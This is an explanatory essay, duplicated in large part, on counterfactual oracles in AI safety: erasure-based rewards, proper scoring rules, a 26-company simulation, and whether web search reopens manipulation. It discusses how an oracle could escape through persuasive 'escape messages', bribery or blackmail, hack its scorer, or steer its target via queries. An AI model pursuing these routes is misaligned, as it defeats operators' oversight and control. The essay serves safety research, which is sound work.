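# Counterfactual oracles that search the web: does erasing the answer still remove the motive to manipulate?

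## What is a counterfactual oracle, and why does erasing its answer remove the motive to manipulate?

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only when a machine erases its answer before anyone reads it. Erasure is rare and random. When it happens, an automatic scorer keeps a hidden copy of the answer and later compares it with events. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. The oracle therefore gains nothing by swaying readers, and does best by predicting what will happen if nobody sees its prediction.

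*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) sets out the design and the argument for it. The argument applies to a system whose only output is its answer, whereas an oracle that searches the web also sends out search queries while it works.

### Why accuracy alone is a dangerous reward

An oracle is attractive because it has so few ways to act on the world. Its builders can seal it in a computer whose only connection to the outside is the answer it prints. But people act on its answers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. The prediction makes investors and business partners lose confidence, which bankrupts the company and earns the system a reward if it is rewarded for being right.

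The incentive shows up in a small calculation. Write F for the target, the quantity in the world that the oracle has to predict, and o for its answer. Suppose the oracle's reward is −(F − o)², so that larger errors cost more. If people read the answer, F may depend on o, and the expected reward splits into two parts:

E[−(F − o)² | o] = −(E(F | o) − o)² − Var(F | o)

The first part reaches its best value, zero, whenever the world changes to match the answer. The second part improves when the answer makes the target less variable. An oracle with this reward therefore gains from self-fulfilling prophecies, and it gains most from those that leave the target least variable. For example, it could gain from a forecast that drives a company into bankruptcy, because a bankrupt company's share price is very easy to predict. *underspecification of oracle ai*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion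 site for AI safety researchers, also argues, without the algebra, that scoring oracles on predictive accuracy gives them an incentive to make the world more predictable.

Armstrong and O'Rourke worried that a sufficiently capable oracle might get its operators to give it more control by feigning benevolence, or by bribing or blackmailing them. It might also give answers whose side effects lead to its release. Nobody knows how easy this would be, so they assumed the worst. In their model, the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs, e, would eventually get it released, and release brings the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle in that model therefore outputs e whatever the question. They justify these assumptions by arguing that a design that is safe in the hardest case is also safe in easier ones.

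One simple remedy is to switch the oracle off after each answer and never read what it wrote. This is safe but useless, because the oracle then has no reason to answer well. The counterfactual design keeps the safety of unread answers but still produces useful ones.

### One episode, erased and unerased

In one of the paper's examples, users ask the oracle what a company's share price will be in three months. Before the users see the answer, an erasure event, E, occurs with a small probability ε. The oracle has to choose its answer without knowing whether E will occur.

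If there is no erasure, the operators immediately give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down. Users read the answer only after that, so by the time anyone sees a manipulative sentence, the episode is over and the oracle's reward is fixed.

If erasure occurs, no human ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits out the three months, takes the actual share price from a source the designers chose in advance, and rewards the oracle according to how close its answer was, which ends the episode.

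In an unerased episode, the escape message e may well manipulate its readers, but it gets zero reward, as any other answer would. In an erased episode, nobody reads e, and it is scored as a bad forecast of a share price. So e never scores higher than an honest forecast, and it scores lower whenever the episode is erased. *Understanding Agent Incentives* describes the same arrangement as a coin flip between a "read mode" and a "reward mode", and draws both as causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what. The read-mode diagram has no arrows into the reward, because the reward is always zero, and the reward-mode diagram has no arrow from the answer to the world, because nobody reads the answer. The paper concludes that whenever the system has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the ability to do so.

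People read the oracle's answers only in episodes where it receives no reward. If the oracle could detect that it was in such an episode, its reward would not favor a careful forecast over gibberish or an escape message. The answers people read are useful because the oracle can't detect this. It must choose one answer for both cases, and it is rewarded only when that answer is erased.

### Why the best answer is E(F|E)

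The reward in full is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule is a formula whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation of F. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a family of them. For any strictly convex, differentiable function g (a smooth curve that bends upwards everywhere), the rule is

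S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o)

This rewards honesty because the oracle's expected score is highest when it reports what it actually expects. Suppose its expectation of F is m. The expected score of an answer o is then g(o) + (m − o)g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent, the straight line that touches the curve g at o. Because g bends upwards, it lies above each tangent except where they touch. The tangent's height at m is therefore greatest when it touches g at m, so the best answer is o = m.

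With g(o) = o², the rule gives F² − (F − o)², which is the negative squared error, −(F − o)², plus F². Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the oracle has no influence over F², so the two formulas favour the same answer. This is true when the answer is erased, unless the oracle has some other way to change F.

Erasure enters through the factor I_E. Because unerased episodes pay zero, the expected reward of an answer o is

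E(R | o) = ε · E[S(F, o) | E, o]

The probability ε multiplies every answer's expected reward alike, so it has no bearing on which answer is best. What remains is the expected score in the erased case, and there the relevant expectation is E(F | E, o): what F will be on average, given that erasure occurred and that the answer was o. In general this could still depend on o. But when E happens nobody reads o, and an unread answer changes nothing. Hence

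E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o

The right-hand side is a fixed number that the oracle can estimate but cannot influence. Under the proper scoring rule, the oracle's best answer is therefore o = E(F | E), the expected value of the target if no one sees the prediction.

All the safety in the argument sits in that one equation, and a little calculus shows what would follow without it. Let m(o) be the expected value of F when the oracle answers o, and suppose that it varies with o. The slope of the expected score is then

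(m(o) − o)g″(o) + m′(o)g′(o)

The first term pulls the answer towards the truth. The second is the extra gain from moving the target, and it is zero for every choice of g only if m′(o) = 0. The second term can push the oracle away even from a self-consistent prediction, one that would come true once announced (m(o) = o). *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are ways a prediction can affect beliefs about the outcome such that the highest-scoring report is not self-consistent, even where exactly one self-consistent report exists. In the paper's toy setting, reports that were off by more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. A better scoring rule can shrink the problem in some cases (the same paper constructs such rules for yes-or-no questions), but it cannot replace the erasure.

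The argument doesn't need a reward. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), Armstrong rebuilt the design as a plain sequence predictor, after Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked whether the reward function was necessary. The predictor sees a history of observations and has to predict the next one. On some occasions the operators erase its prediction and add a special message to the history to record the erasure. The predictor must always give its best prediction on the assumption that this message has just appeared. Armstrong restates the crucial equation as a condition on probabilities. Given the history and the erasure, each possible next observation has the same probability whichever prediction the system made. He adds that this holds if the setup is well designed and "there is no information leakage". Comparing the system's forecasts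 with and without the erasure message also gives an estimate of how far a prediction could manipulate its outcome.

Two other papers move the erasure out of the real world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the oracle's situation as two linked worlds, an actual one in which people read the answer and a counterfactual one in which they do not, and attaches the reward only to the second. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes an oracle that chooses its answers by planning in a model of the world, with erasures happening only inside that model. Its users would never lose an answer. The drawback is that the system has to model what happens when nobody reads the answer, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke make that case happen in the real world and measure the result.

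That measurement limits the questions to ones about things that an automatic system can observe in an erased episode, without a human judging the answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment after an erasure, or the oracle has no reason to answer informatively. Several questions can share one erasure event, with their scores added together. The oracle can also name the most likely value of a variable and give its probability. If the expected score for an honestly stated probability p is g(p), where g is an increasing function, the oracle scores best by naming the value with the largest p. Answers can be any length, unlike in the paper's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe.

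### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small simulation in which the oracle is asked to predict the profit of one of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction is erased, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so the first company makes 25 and the last makes nothing. If people read the prediction, investors and customers react to it, and the profit becomes 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of what the oracle predicted. For example, if people read a prediction of 6 for a company that would otherwise have made 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

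The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input was a list of 26 digits, all zero except for a one marking the company in question. It learned only from erased episodes, since the others gave it no feedback. Over training, its squared error in erased episodes fell to zero. Its error in unerased episodes did not, because the network was predicting what profits would be if nobody read the prediction, and in those episodes people had read it.

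We can also calculate the remaining gap from the paper's formula. A perfectly trained oracle predicts 26 − i, and the company then earns 1.3 times that amount. If the questions fall evenly on the 26 companies, the mean squared error in read episodes settles at about 19. The average miss is 3.75, on predictions that average 12.5. An oracle trained on read episodes could reduce this error to zero by finding predictions that come true when the company reads them. For the company that would have made 6, that prediction is 10.5, since 4.2 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. Giving this answer would raise the company's profit by three quarters.

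The simulation is modest evidence. The network could only output a number, had no escape message available and never received feedback from an episode in which its output had an effect, so it could hardly have learned to manipulate anyone. The simulation does show what kind of answer the design produces, and that this answer can be very inaccurate when people use it.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, treats this as a reason to reject counterfactual questions altogether. Someone who reads an answer is not in the world where nobody read it, and they knew that would be so when they asked. If the outcome depends on what the asker comes to believe, the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of values, chosen by a fixed rule so that the oracle cannot choose which self-fulfilling value to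 announce. In the simple case, the set is the interval from the value expected without any information to the self-fulfilling value. For the company above, the interval would run from 6 to 10.5.

The objection is fair, but it concerns usefulness more than safety. If the answer to a question hardly affects the outcome, the world where people read it is nearly the same as the world where it is erased, so the counterfactual forecast is as good as any other. A counterfactual forecast may also be exactly what someone wants as a warning, because they are asking what will go wrong if nobody acts in the hope of preventing it.

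### The same design as supervised learning

So far, the oracle has been an ideal reasoner that calculates which answer will get the highest reward. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restated the proposal in terms of machine learning, where a system learns its behaviour through training. In Dai's reading, an erasure means that the current episode has become a training episode.

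The translation has three parts. First, the oracle learns by supervised training: a simple program measures the distance between its output and a label, the correct value of the target, and training adjusts the oracle to reduce that distance. Second, the learning is online, meaning it never stops, so the oracle can adapt as the world changes. Third, training episodes are chosen at random from the questions users really ask. On the first part, Dai stresses that the label must be produced without any causal influence from the oracle, which ordinary supervised learning takes for granted. People may look at the question while they produce the label, but the oracle's output must stay locked away until the program compares it with the label.

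The random selection comes from Christiano, whose essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes the same mechanism for systems that human evaluators supervise. Engineers usually train a system on labelled data before putting it to use, where it may meet cases that differ from that data. Christiano proposes labelling a random subset of the cases that arise in use, and choosing them only after the system has acted. If the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, it cannot distinguish the training cases from the rest, so a system that behaves well on the training cases must behave well on the others too. Christiano thinks most practical work needs less than this, and would be surprised if researchers ever had to choose the cases with a cryptographic random number generator. He values the proposal because it is a nearly watertight solution that takes fairly few resources.

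Choosing late whether an episode will be used for training keeps the counterfactual oracle from knowing beforehand. If it could tell that an episode was not a training episode, nothing in its training would constrain its answer there, and those are the answers people read.

The more recent *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) goes further in separating training from consequences. It describes a predictor that is trained on a fixed dataset, without ever using the effects of its deployed predictions as a reward signal. Observations made after deployment may be used in a later training run, but not in the current one. A counterfactual oracle, by contrast, keeps learning from events that happen after it answers, and relies on erasure to keep its own influence out of them. This gives it fresher data but makes it depend far more heavily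 on nothing leaking out.

### What the argument takes for granted

The result o = E(F | E) holds only if the oracle can affect the world solely through its answer and the reward ends with the episode. The scorer must also be secure against the oracle, and the value it uses as the truth must be independent of the oracle.

Armstrong and O'Rourke explicitly assume that the oracle is perfectly confined, with a single output channel, and ask what danger remains. Without this assumption, the crucial equation is no longer justified, because erasing the answer o does not remove other traces the oracle may have left, such as a search request sent during an erased episode.

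Commenters questioned the condition on the reward when Armstrong announced the work in a post called *Oracle paper*. One imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same escape message. Eventually an answer would not be erased, the user would read the message, and the oracle would be free to collect whatever it liked. Armstrong replied that the reward covers a single episode, which ends before the user reads anything, so an oracle that maximises this reward has no motive to influence what comes later. The commenter asked whether this just assumed that the AI would play nice. Armstrong answered that the designers choose the oracle's goal and can, at least in theory, make it an episodic one. Another commenter raised a problem that might remain even with an episodic goal. An oracle could reason that, if it gives an escape message, similar oracles before it have probably done the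 same, so one of them may already be free and about to release it before the shutdown. Its answer cannot cause this, but an oracle that treats its own choices as evidence about the choices of others might still act on that reasoning. The design therefore also needs an oracle that considers only what its answer causes.

Most of the remaining doubts concern the scorer and the label. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* claims safety only as long as the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic scoring system, and it forbids operators from putting an erased question to a second oracle, because that oracle's published answer could influence the target. Dai added cases in which the interference comes from outside. The oracle might predict that a hostile government or another AI will one day control the source of its labels, and shape its answers to suit that government or AI. Or it might come to believe it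 is in a simulation whose operators will alter the training signal at a chosen moment. Dai did not think these problems were unique to counterfactual oracles, but thought the paper was wrong or misleading to describe its designs as "both safe and useful".

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, raised a more basic objection in a comment under Dai's post. He argued that the loss comes from a physical machine that is not causally independent of the oracle. If the proposal amounts to making the grading system very hard to hack, it has the same problems as keeping an AI in a box, because you are "still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you". On this view, erasure moves the difficulty from the human reader to the box and the scorer without solving it.

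Dai replied that there would be little to attack. The output sits in a memory buffer and gets only minimal processing before a simple distance formula compares it with a label from an independent source. Dai thought an oracle might conceivably hack even that, but that the risk was much smaller than in a system whose labels people produce after reading its output. I see no reason to dispute this, since a simple formula offers far fewer ways to attack than a person who can be persuaded. But it doesn't refute Turner's objection, which was about what the system is trying to do.

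## What is a counterfactual oracle, and why does erasing its answer remove the motive to manipulate?

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. A counterfactual oracle receives a reward only when a machine erases its answer before anyone reads it, which happens rarely and at random. An automatic scorer then keeps a hidden copy of the answer and later compares it with events. In every other case, people read the answer and the oracle receives no reward. It therefore cannot increase its reward by influencing readers, and it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody sees the prediction.

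*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) sets out the design and the argument for it. The argument covers a system that outputs only its answer, whereas an oracle that searches the web also sends out queries while it works.

### Why accuracy alone is a dangerous reward

An oracle is appealing because it can do little except answer questions. Its builders can seal it in a computer whose only connection to the outside is the answer it prints. But people act on its answers, so it can still affect the world. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the example of a respected system that predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors and other stakeholders lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt. If the system is rewarded for being right, it gets the reward even though its prediction caused the bankruptcy.

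The incentive shows up in a small calculation. Write F for the target, the quantity in the world that the oracle has to predict, and o for its answer. Suppose the oracle's reward is −(F − o)², so that larger errors cost more. If people read the answer, F may depend on o, and the expected reward splits in two:

E[−(F − o)² | o] = −(E(F | o) − o)² − Var(F | o)

The squared term is zero, its best value, whenever the answer brings about the outcome it predicts. The variance term improves when the answer makes the target less variable. An oracle with this reward therefore gains from self-fulfilling prophecies, and most from those that leave little uncertainty about the outcome. For example, an oracle forecasting a company's share price could score well by giving an answer that bankrupts the company, because the price would then be very easy to forecast. *underspecification of oracle ai*, a post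 on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, also argues, without the algebra, that scoring oracles on predictive accuracy gives them an incentive to make the world more predictable.

Armstrong and O'Rourke worry that a sufficiently capable oracle might persuade its operators to give it more control, through feigned benevolence, bribery or blackmail, or give answers whose side effects lead to its release. Nobody knows how easy this would be, so they assume the worst. In their model, the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs, called e, would eventually lead to its release, and release brings the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle in this model outputs e whatever the question. They defend this pessimistic assumption by arguing that a solution for the hardest case also gives assurance in easier ones.

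Switching the oracle off after every answer and never reading any of them would be safe but useless, because the oracle would have no reason to answer well. The counterfactual design keeps the safety of the unread answer and still gets useful answers.

### One episode, erased and unerased

In one of the paper's examples, users ask the oracle what a company's share price will be in three months. The oracle's answer does not go straight to the users. An erasure event, E, occurs with a small probability ε, and the oracle has to choose its answer without knowing whether E will occur.

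If the answer isn't erased, the operators immediately shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and users read the answer only afterwards. A manipulative answer therefore can't affect the oracle's reward, because the episode is over before anyone reads it.

If erasure occurs, no human ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits the three months, takes the actual share price from a source the designers chose in advance, and rewards the oracle according to how close its answer was, which ends the episode.

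In an unerased episode, the escape message e may well work on its readers, but its reward is zero, as it would be for any other answer. In an erased episode nobody reads e, and the scorer treats it as a bad forecast of a share price. So e never scores higher than an honest forecast, and it scores lower in every erased episode. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* describes the same arrangement as a coin flip between a "read mode" and a "reward mode", and draws each as a graph of what affects what. In read mode the arrows into the reward disappear, because the reward is always zero. In reward mode the arrow from the answer to the world disappears, because nobody reads the answer, so the system can't influence the world in the only mode where it would have an incentive to.

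People read the oracle's answers only in episodes where it gets no reward. If the oracle could detect these episodes, it would have no incentive to give a careful forecast rather than gibberish or an escape message. Because it can't tell whether its answer will be erased, it must choose one answer for both cases. It is rewarded only in the erased case, so the incentive to forecast carefully there also makes the answers people read useful.

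### Why the best answer is E(F|E)

The reward in full is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule is a formula whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation of F. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a family of them. For any strictly convex, differentiable function g (a smooth curve that bends upwards everywhere), the rule is

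S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o)

This rewards honesty because the oracle gets its highest expected score by reporting its actual expectation of F. Call that expectation m. The expected score of an answer o is then g(o) + (m − o)g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to g at o. Because g curves upwards, each tangent lies below it except at the point of contact. The expected score is therefore g(m) if the oracle answers m, and lower for any other answer.

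With g(o) = o², the rule gives F² − (F − o)², which differs from the negative squared error, −(F − o)², only by the term F². According to the paper, the oracle has no influence over F², so the same answer scores best under both formulas. This holds when the answer is erased, but it would fail if the oracle could influence F by some means other than its answer.

Erasure enters through the factor I_E. Because unerased episodes pay zero, the expected reward of an answer o is

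E(R | o) = ε · E[S(F, o) | E, o]

The probability ε multiplies every answer's expected reward alike, so it has no bearing on which answer is best. What remains is the expected score in the erased case, and there the relevant expectation is E(F | E, o): what F will be on average, given that erasure occurred and that the answer was o. In general this could still depend on o. But when E happens nobody reads o, and an unread answer changes nothing. Hence

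E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o

The right-hand side is a number that the oracle can estimate but cannot influence. Because the scoring rule is proper, the oracle's best answer is o = E(F | E), the expected value of the target in a world where no one sees the prediction.

All the safety in the argument sits in that one equation, and a little calculus shows what would follow without it. Let m(o) be the expected value of F when the oracle answers o, and suppose that it varies with o. The slope of the expected score is then

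(m(o) − o)g″(o) + m′(o)g′(o)

The term with g″ pulls the answer towards the truth. The term with m′ is the extra gain from moving the target, and it vanishes for every choice of g only if m′(o) is zero. Even at a self-consistent prediction, one that would come true once announced (m(o) = o), this extra gain can still push the oracle away. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, a prediction can affect beliefs about the outcome in such a way that the report with the highest expected score is not self-consistent, even where exactly one self-consistent report exists. In the paper's toy setting, reports that were off by more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. A better scoring rule can shrink the problem in some cases, and the paper constructs rules that do so for yes-or-no questions, but the rule cannot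 replace erasure.

The argument also works without a reward. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, rebuilt the design as a plain sequence predictor after the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the reward function was necessary. The predictor sees a history of observations and has to predict the next one. Sometimes the operators erase its prediction and add a special message to the history to record the erasure. The predictor must always give the best prediction on the assumption that this message has just appeared. The crucial equation becomes a condition on probabilities. Given the history and the erasure, each possible next observation has the same probability whichever prediction the system made. Armstrong says this depends on a good setup in which "there is no information leakage". Comparing the system's forecasts with and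 without the erasure message also gives an estimate of how far the system could manipulate the outcome through its prediction.

Others have moved the erasure out of the real world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the oracle with two linked worlds, an actual one in which people read the answer and a counterfactual one in which they do not, and bases the reward only on the counterfactual world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes an oracle that chooses its answers by planning in a model of the world, with erasures happening only inside that model. Users of such a system would never lose an answer, but the system would have to model what happens when nobody reads it. The original design physically erases some answers and measures what follows.

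That measurement limits the questions one can ask. An automatic system must be able to observe the target after an erasure, without a human judging the answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment in the erased episodes, or the oracle has no reason to answer informatively. Several questions can share one erasure event, with their scores added together as the reward. The oracle can also name the most likely value of a variable and give its probability. The expected score for an honest probability p is g(p), so if g is an increasing function, the oracle gains by naming the value with the largest p. The answer can be any length, unlike in the paper's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which may only choose from a limited list of answers that its designers consider safe.

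### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small simulation of 26 fictional companies, in which the oracle has to predict the profit of whichever company the question names. When the prediction is erased, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so the first company makes 25 and the last makes nothing. When investors and consumers read the prediction, they react to it, and the profit becomes 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For example, if they read a prediction of 6 for a company that would have made 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

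The oracle was a simple neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input was a list of 26 digits, with a one marking the company in question and zeros everywhere else. It learned only from erased episodes, since the others gave it no feedback. Over training, its squared error in erased episodes fell to zero. Its error in unerased episodes did not, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody read the prediction, and in those episodes people had read it.

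The paper's formula gives the size of the remaining gap. A perfectly trained oracle predicts 26 − i, and the company then earns 1.3 times that amount. If the questions are spread evenly over the 26 companies, the mean squared error in read episodes settles at about 19, with an average miss of 3.75 on predictions that average 12.5. An oracle that trained on read episodes could reduce this error to zero by predicting the profit that its own prediction would bring about. For the company that would have made 6, that prediction is 10.5, since 4.2 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. The prediction would then be accurate, but it would also have raised the company's profit by 75 per cent.

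The simulation is modest evidence. The network could only output a number, had no escape message available and never received feedback from an episode in which its output had an effect, so it could hardly have learned to manipulate anyone. The simulation does show the kind of answer the design produces, and that this answer can be very inaccurate in the world where people use it.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, gives this as a reason not to rely on counterfactual questions. Someone who reads the answer is not in the world where nobody read it, and they knew when asking that they would not be. If the outcome depends on what the asker comes to believe, the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of values determined by a fixed rule, so that it cannot choose which self-fulfilling value to announce.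 In the simple case, the set is an interval from the value expected without information to the self-fulfilling value. For the company above, it would run from 6 to 10.5.

The objection is fair, though it concerns usefulness more than safety. If reading the answer would hardly change the outcome, the counterfactual forecast is as useful as any other. It may also be exactly what is needed for a warning, because someone who asks what will go wrong if nobody acts hopes to prevent it.

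### The same design as supervised learning

In the derivation, the oracle is an ideal reasoner that calculates which answer would get the highest reward. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restated the proposal in machine learning terms, where a system learns its behaviour through training. In Dai's reading, an erasure means that the current episode has become a training episode.

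The oracle then learns by supervised training. A simple program measures the distance between the oracle's output and a label, the correct value of the target, and the training procedure adjusts the oracle to reduce that distance. The learning is online, meaning it never stops, so the oracle can adapt as the world changes. Training episodes are chosen at random from the questions users really ask. Dai stresses that the oracle must have no causal influence on the label, a condition that ordinary supervised learning takes for granted. People may look at the question while they produce the label, but the oracle's output must stay in a protected system until it is compared with the label.

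The account of random selection comes from Christiano's essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which describes the same mechanism for systems under human supervision. Engineers usually train a system on labelled data and then put it to use, where it may meet cases that differ from its training data. Christiano proposes to label a random subset of the cases that arise in use, choosing them only after the system has acted on them. If the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, it cannot tell training from use and behave differently in each. A system that behaves well in training must therefore behave well in use. Christiano regards this as more than most practical work needs, and would be surprised if researchers ever had to draw the cases with a cryptographic random number generator. He values the proposal because it shows that a nearly watertight solution exists and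 requires fairly few resources.

The choice of whether an episode is used for training has to come late so that the counterfactual oracle can't predict it. If the system could tell beforehand that an episode was not a training episode, its training would not constrain its answer there, and people read the answers from those episodes.

A more recent proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), further separates training from consequences. Its predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and the effects of its deployed predictions are never used as a reward signal. Observations made after deployment may enter the dataset for a later training run, but never the current one. A counterfactual oracle, by contrast, keeps learning from events that happen after it answers, and relies on erasure to keep its own influence out of them. This gives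 it fresher data but makes it depend far more on nothing leaking out.

### What the argument takes for granted

The result o = E(F | E) holds only if the answer is the oracle's only way of affecting the world and the reward ends with the episode. The scorer must also be secure against the oracle, and the value it uses as the truth must be independent of the oracle.

Armstrong and O'Rourke explicitly assume perfect confinement, with the answer as the oracle's single output channel, and ask what danger is left. Without this assumption, the crucial equation is no longer justified, because erasing the answer o does not remove other traces the oracle may have left, such as a search request sent during an erased episode.

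When Armstrong announced the work in a post called *Oracle paper*, the sharpest questions were about the condition on the reward. One commenter imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same escape message. Eventually an episode would go unerased, the user would read the message, and the oracle would get its maximum reward. Armstrong replied that the reward covers a single episode, which ends before the user reads anything, so an oracle that maximises this reward gains nothing from what happens later. Asked whether this just assumed that the AI would play nice, he answered that the designers give the oracle its goal and can, at least in theory, make it an episodic one. Another commenter pointed out that an episodic goal might not be enough. An oracle could reason that, if it gives an escape message, similar oracles before it have probably done the same, so one of them may already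 have escaped and be about to free it before the shutdown. Its answer can't cause that, but an oracle that treats its own choices as evidence about the choices of others might still give the escape message. The design therefore also needs an oracle that considers only what its answer causes.

Most of the remaining doubts concern the scorer and the label. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* claims safety only as long as the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic scoring system. It also forbids operators from asking a second oracle a question whose answer was erased, because the second oracle's published answer could influence the target. Dai added cases of outside interference. The oracle might predict that an unfriendly government or another AI will one day control the source of its labels, and shape its answers to suit that government or AI. Or it might believe it is in a simulation whose operators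 will alter the training signal at some chosen moment. Dai did not think these problems were unique to counterfactual oracles, but thought the paper was wrong or misleading to describe its designs as "both safe and useful".

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who comments as TurnTrout, raised a more basic objection under Dai's post. He argued that the loss comes from a physical system, which is not causally independent of the oracle. If the proposal amounts to making the grading system very hard to hack, it has the same problems as keeping an AI in a box, because one is "still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you". On this view, erasure only moves the difficulty from the human reader to the box and the scorer.

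Dai replied that the oracle would have little to attack. Its output would sit in a memory buffer with minimal processing, and a simple distance formula would compare it with a label from an independent source. An oracle might conceivably hack even that, but the risk seemed to Dai much smaller than in a system whose labels people produce after reading its output. The comparison is hard to dispute, since a distance formula gives an oracle much less to exploit than a person who can be persuaded. But it does not refute Turner, whose complaint was also about what the system is trying to do.

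Christiano answered that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which adjusts a system's internal settings step by step to reduce the loss, would not optimise for hacking the scorer. He treated the worry as a question of inner alignment, meaning whether training yields a system that really pursues the goal it was scored on. Dai replied that one system might minimise the true distance between its output and the label, while another might minimise the number the scorer computes, and the two would behave identically in every training episode without hacking. At first Dai thought that reliably getting the first kind of system would resolve Turner's complaint, but he withdrew this because the label is also part of the world, so a system can reduce the true distance by changing the label. The design needs a system that minimises the distance while reasoning as though it had no influence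 on the label, even where it has some. Dai called that a rather unnatural kind of agent, and left open whether training could be made to converge on one.

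## Does the argument still hold when the oracle searches the web in every episode?

The argument generally fails if the oracle searches the web in every episode. Erasing the answer prevents the answer from changing the target, but the oracle has already sent its search requests, and those can change the target too. Since the oracle also sends requests in rewarded episodes, it benefits if they change the target in a way that raises its score. It still reports what it expects, but it may have altered the world it is forecasting to get a better score.

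Nobody seems to have published this derivation for an oracle that searches the web. Armstrong and O'Rourke exclude the case by assuming that the answer is the oracle's only channel to the outside world. The derivation here extends their algebra to that case and draws on research about forecasters who can influence what they forecast.

### The derivation with a query in it

Users ask about the target F. The oracle sends a query q, which may be a search or a page visit, and outside servers return a reply r. The oracle reads the reply and gives its answer o, and a random draw determines whether a machine erases the answer. The designers could also make this draw earlier, as long as the oracle doesn't know the result when it chooses q. One query is enough to show the problem. For an oracle that searches many times, q can stand for its whole search plan.

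The reward is still R = I_E · S(F, o), so after the reply the expected reward of an answer is

E(R | q, r, o) = ε · E[S(F, o) | E, q, r, o]

In an erased episode nobody reads o, so the target still does not depend on it:

E(F | E, q, r, o) = E(F | E, q, r) for every o

The scoring rule is proper, so the best answer is o = E(F | E, q, r). Once the query is out, the oracle can't gain by shading its answer. To protect the query as well, the design would need a second equation:

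E(F | E, q) = E(F | E) for every q

The setup doesn't justify this equation. The original held because an unread answer changes nothing, but here at least one outside server has received and processed the query. If any consequence of that affects the target, the left-hand side depends on q, which the oracle chooses.

An informative query also changes the oracle's forecast, so learning about F must be distinguished from steering it. If a query only provides information, a given reply may raise or lower the forecast, but the average forecast over all possible replies equals the forecast before the query. A query that steers F shifts that average or changes how widely F varies around it. For a query to be harmless, the whole probability distribution of F in erased episodes, not just its mean, must therefore be the same whichever query the oracle sends.

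The theory of proper scoring rules has long relied on an assumption of this kind. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote McCarthy's 1956 assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the predicted event. They then drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases makes policymakers impose social distancing, which prevents the cases, so no single forecast can be right. The forecaster can avoid this problem by making a conditional forecast, which gives one prediction with distancing and another without it. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the policy, and nothing else links the policy to the outcome, a correct conditional forecast exists.

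Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can still fail to elicit an honest forecast, because the forecast influences which policy people choose and the expected score depends on that choice. A searching oracle is in a similar position, with the query playing the role of the policy. Its answer is correct given the query, but some queries lead to better scores than others. Raising the score is even easier for the oracle than for the forecaster in the Covid example, who might have to distort a forecast to bring about the highest-scoring policy. The oracle can send the query itself and then answer truthfully.

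### Where the query enters the causal diagram

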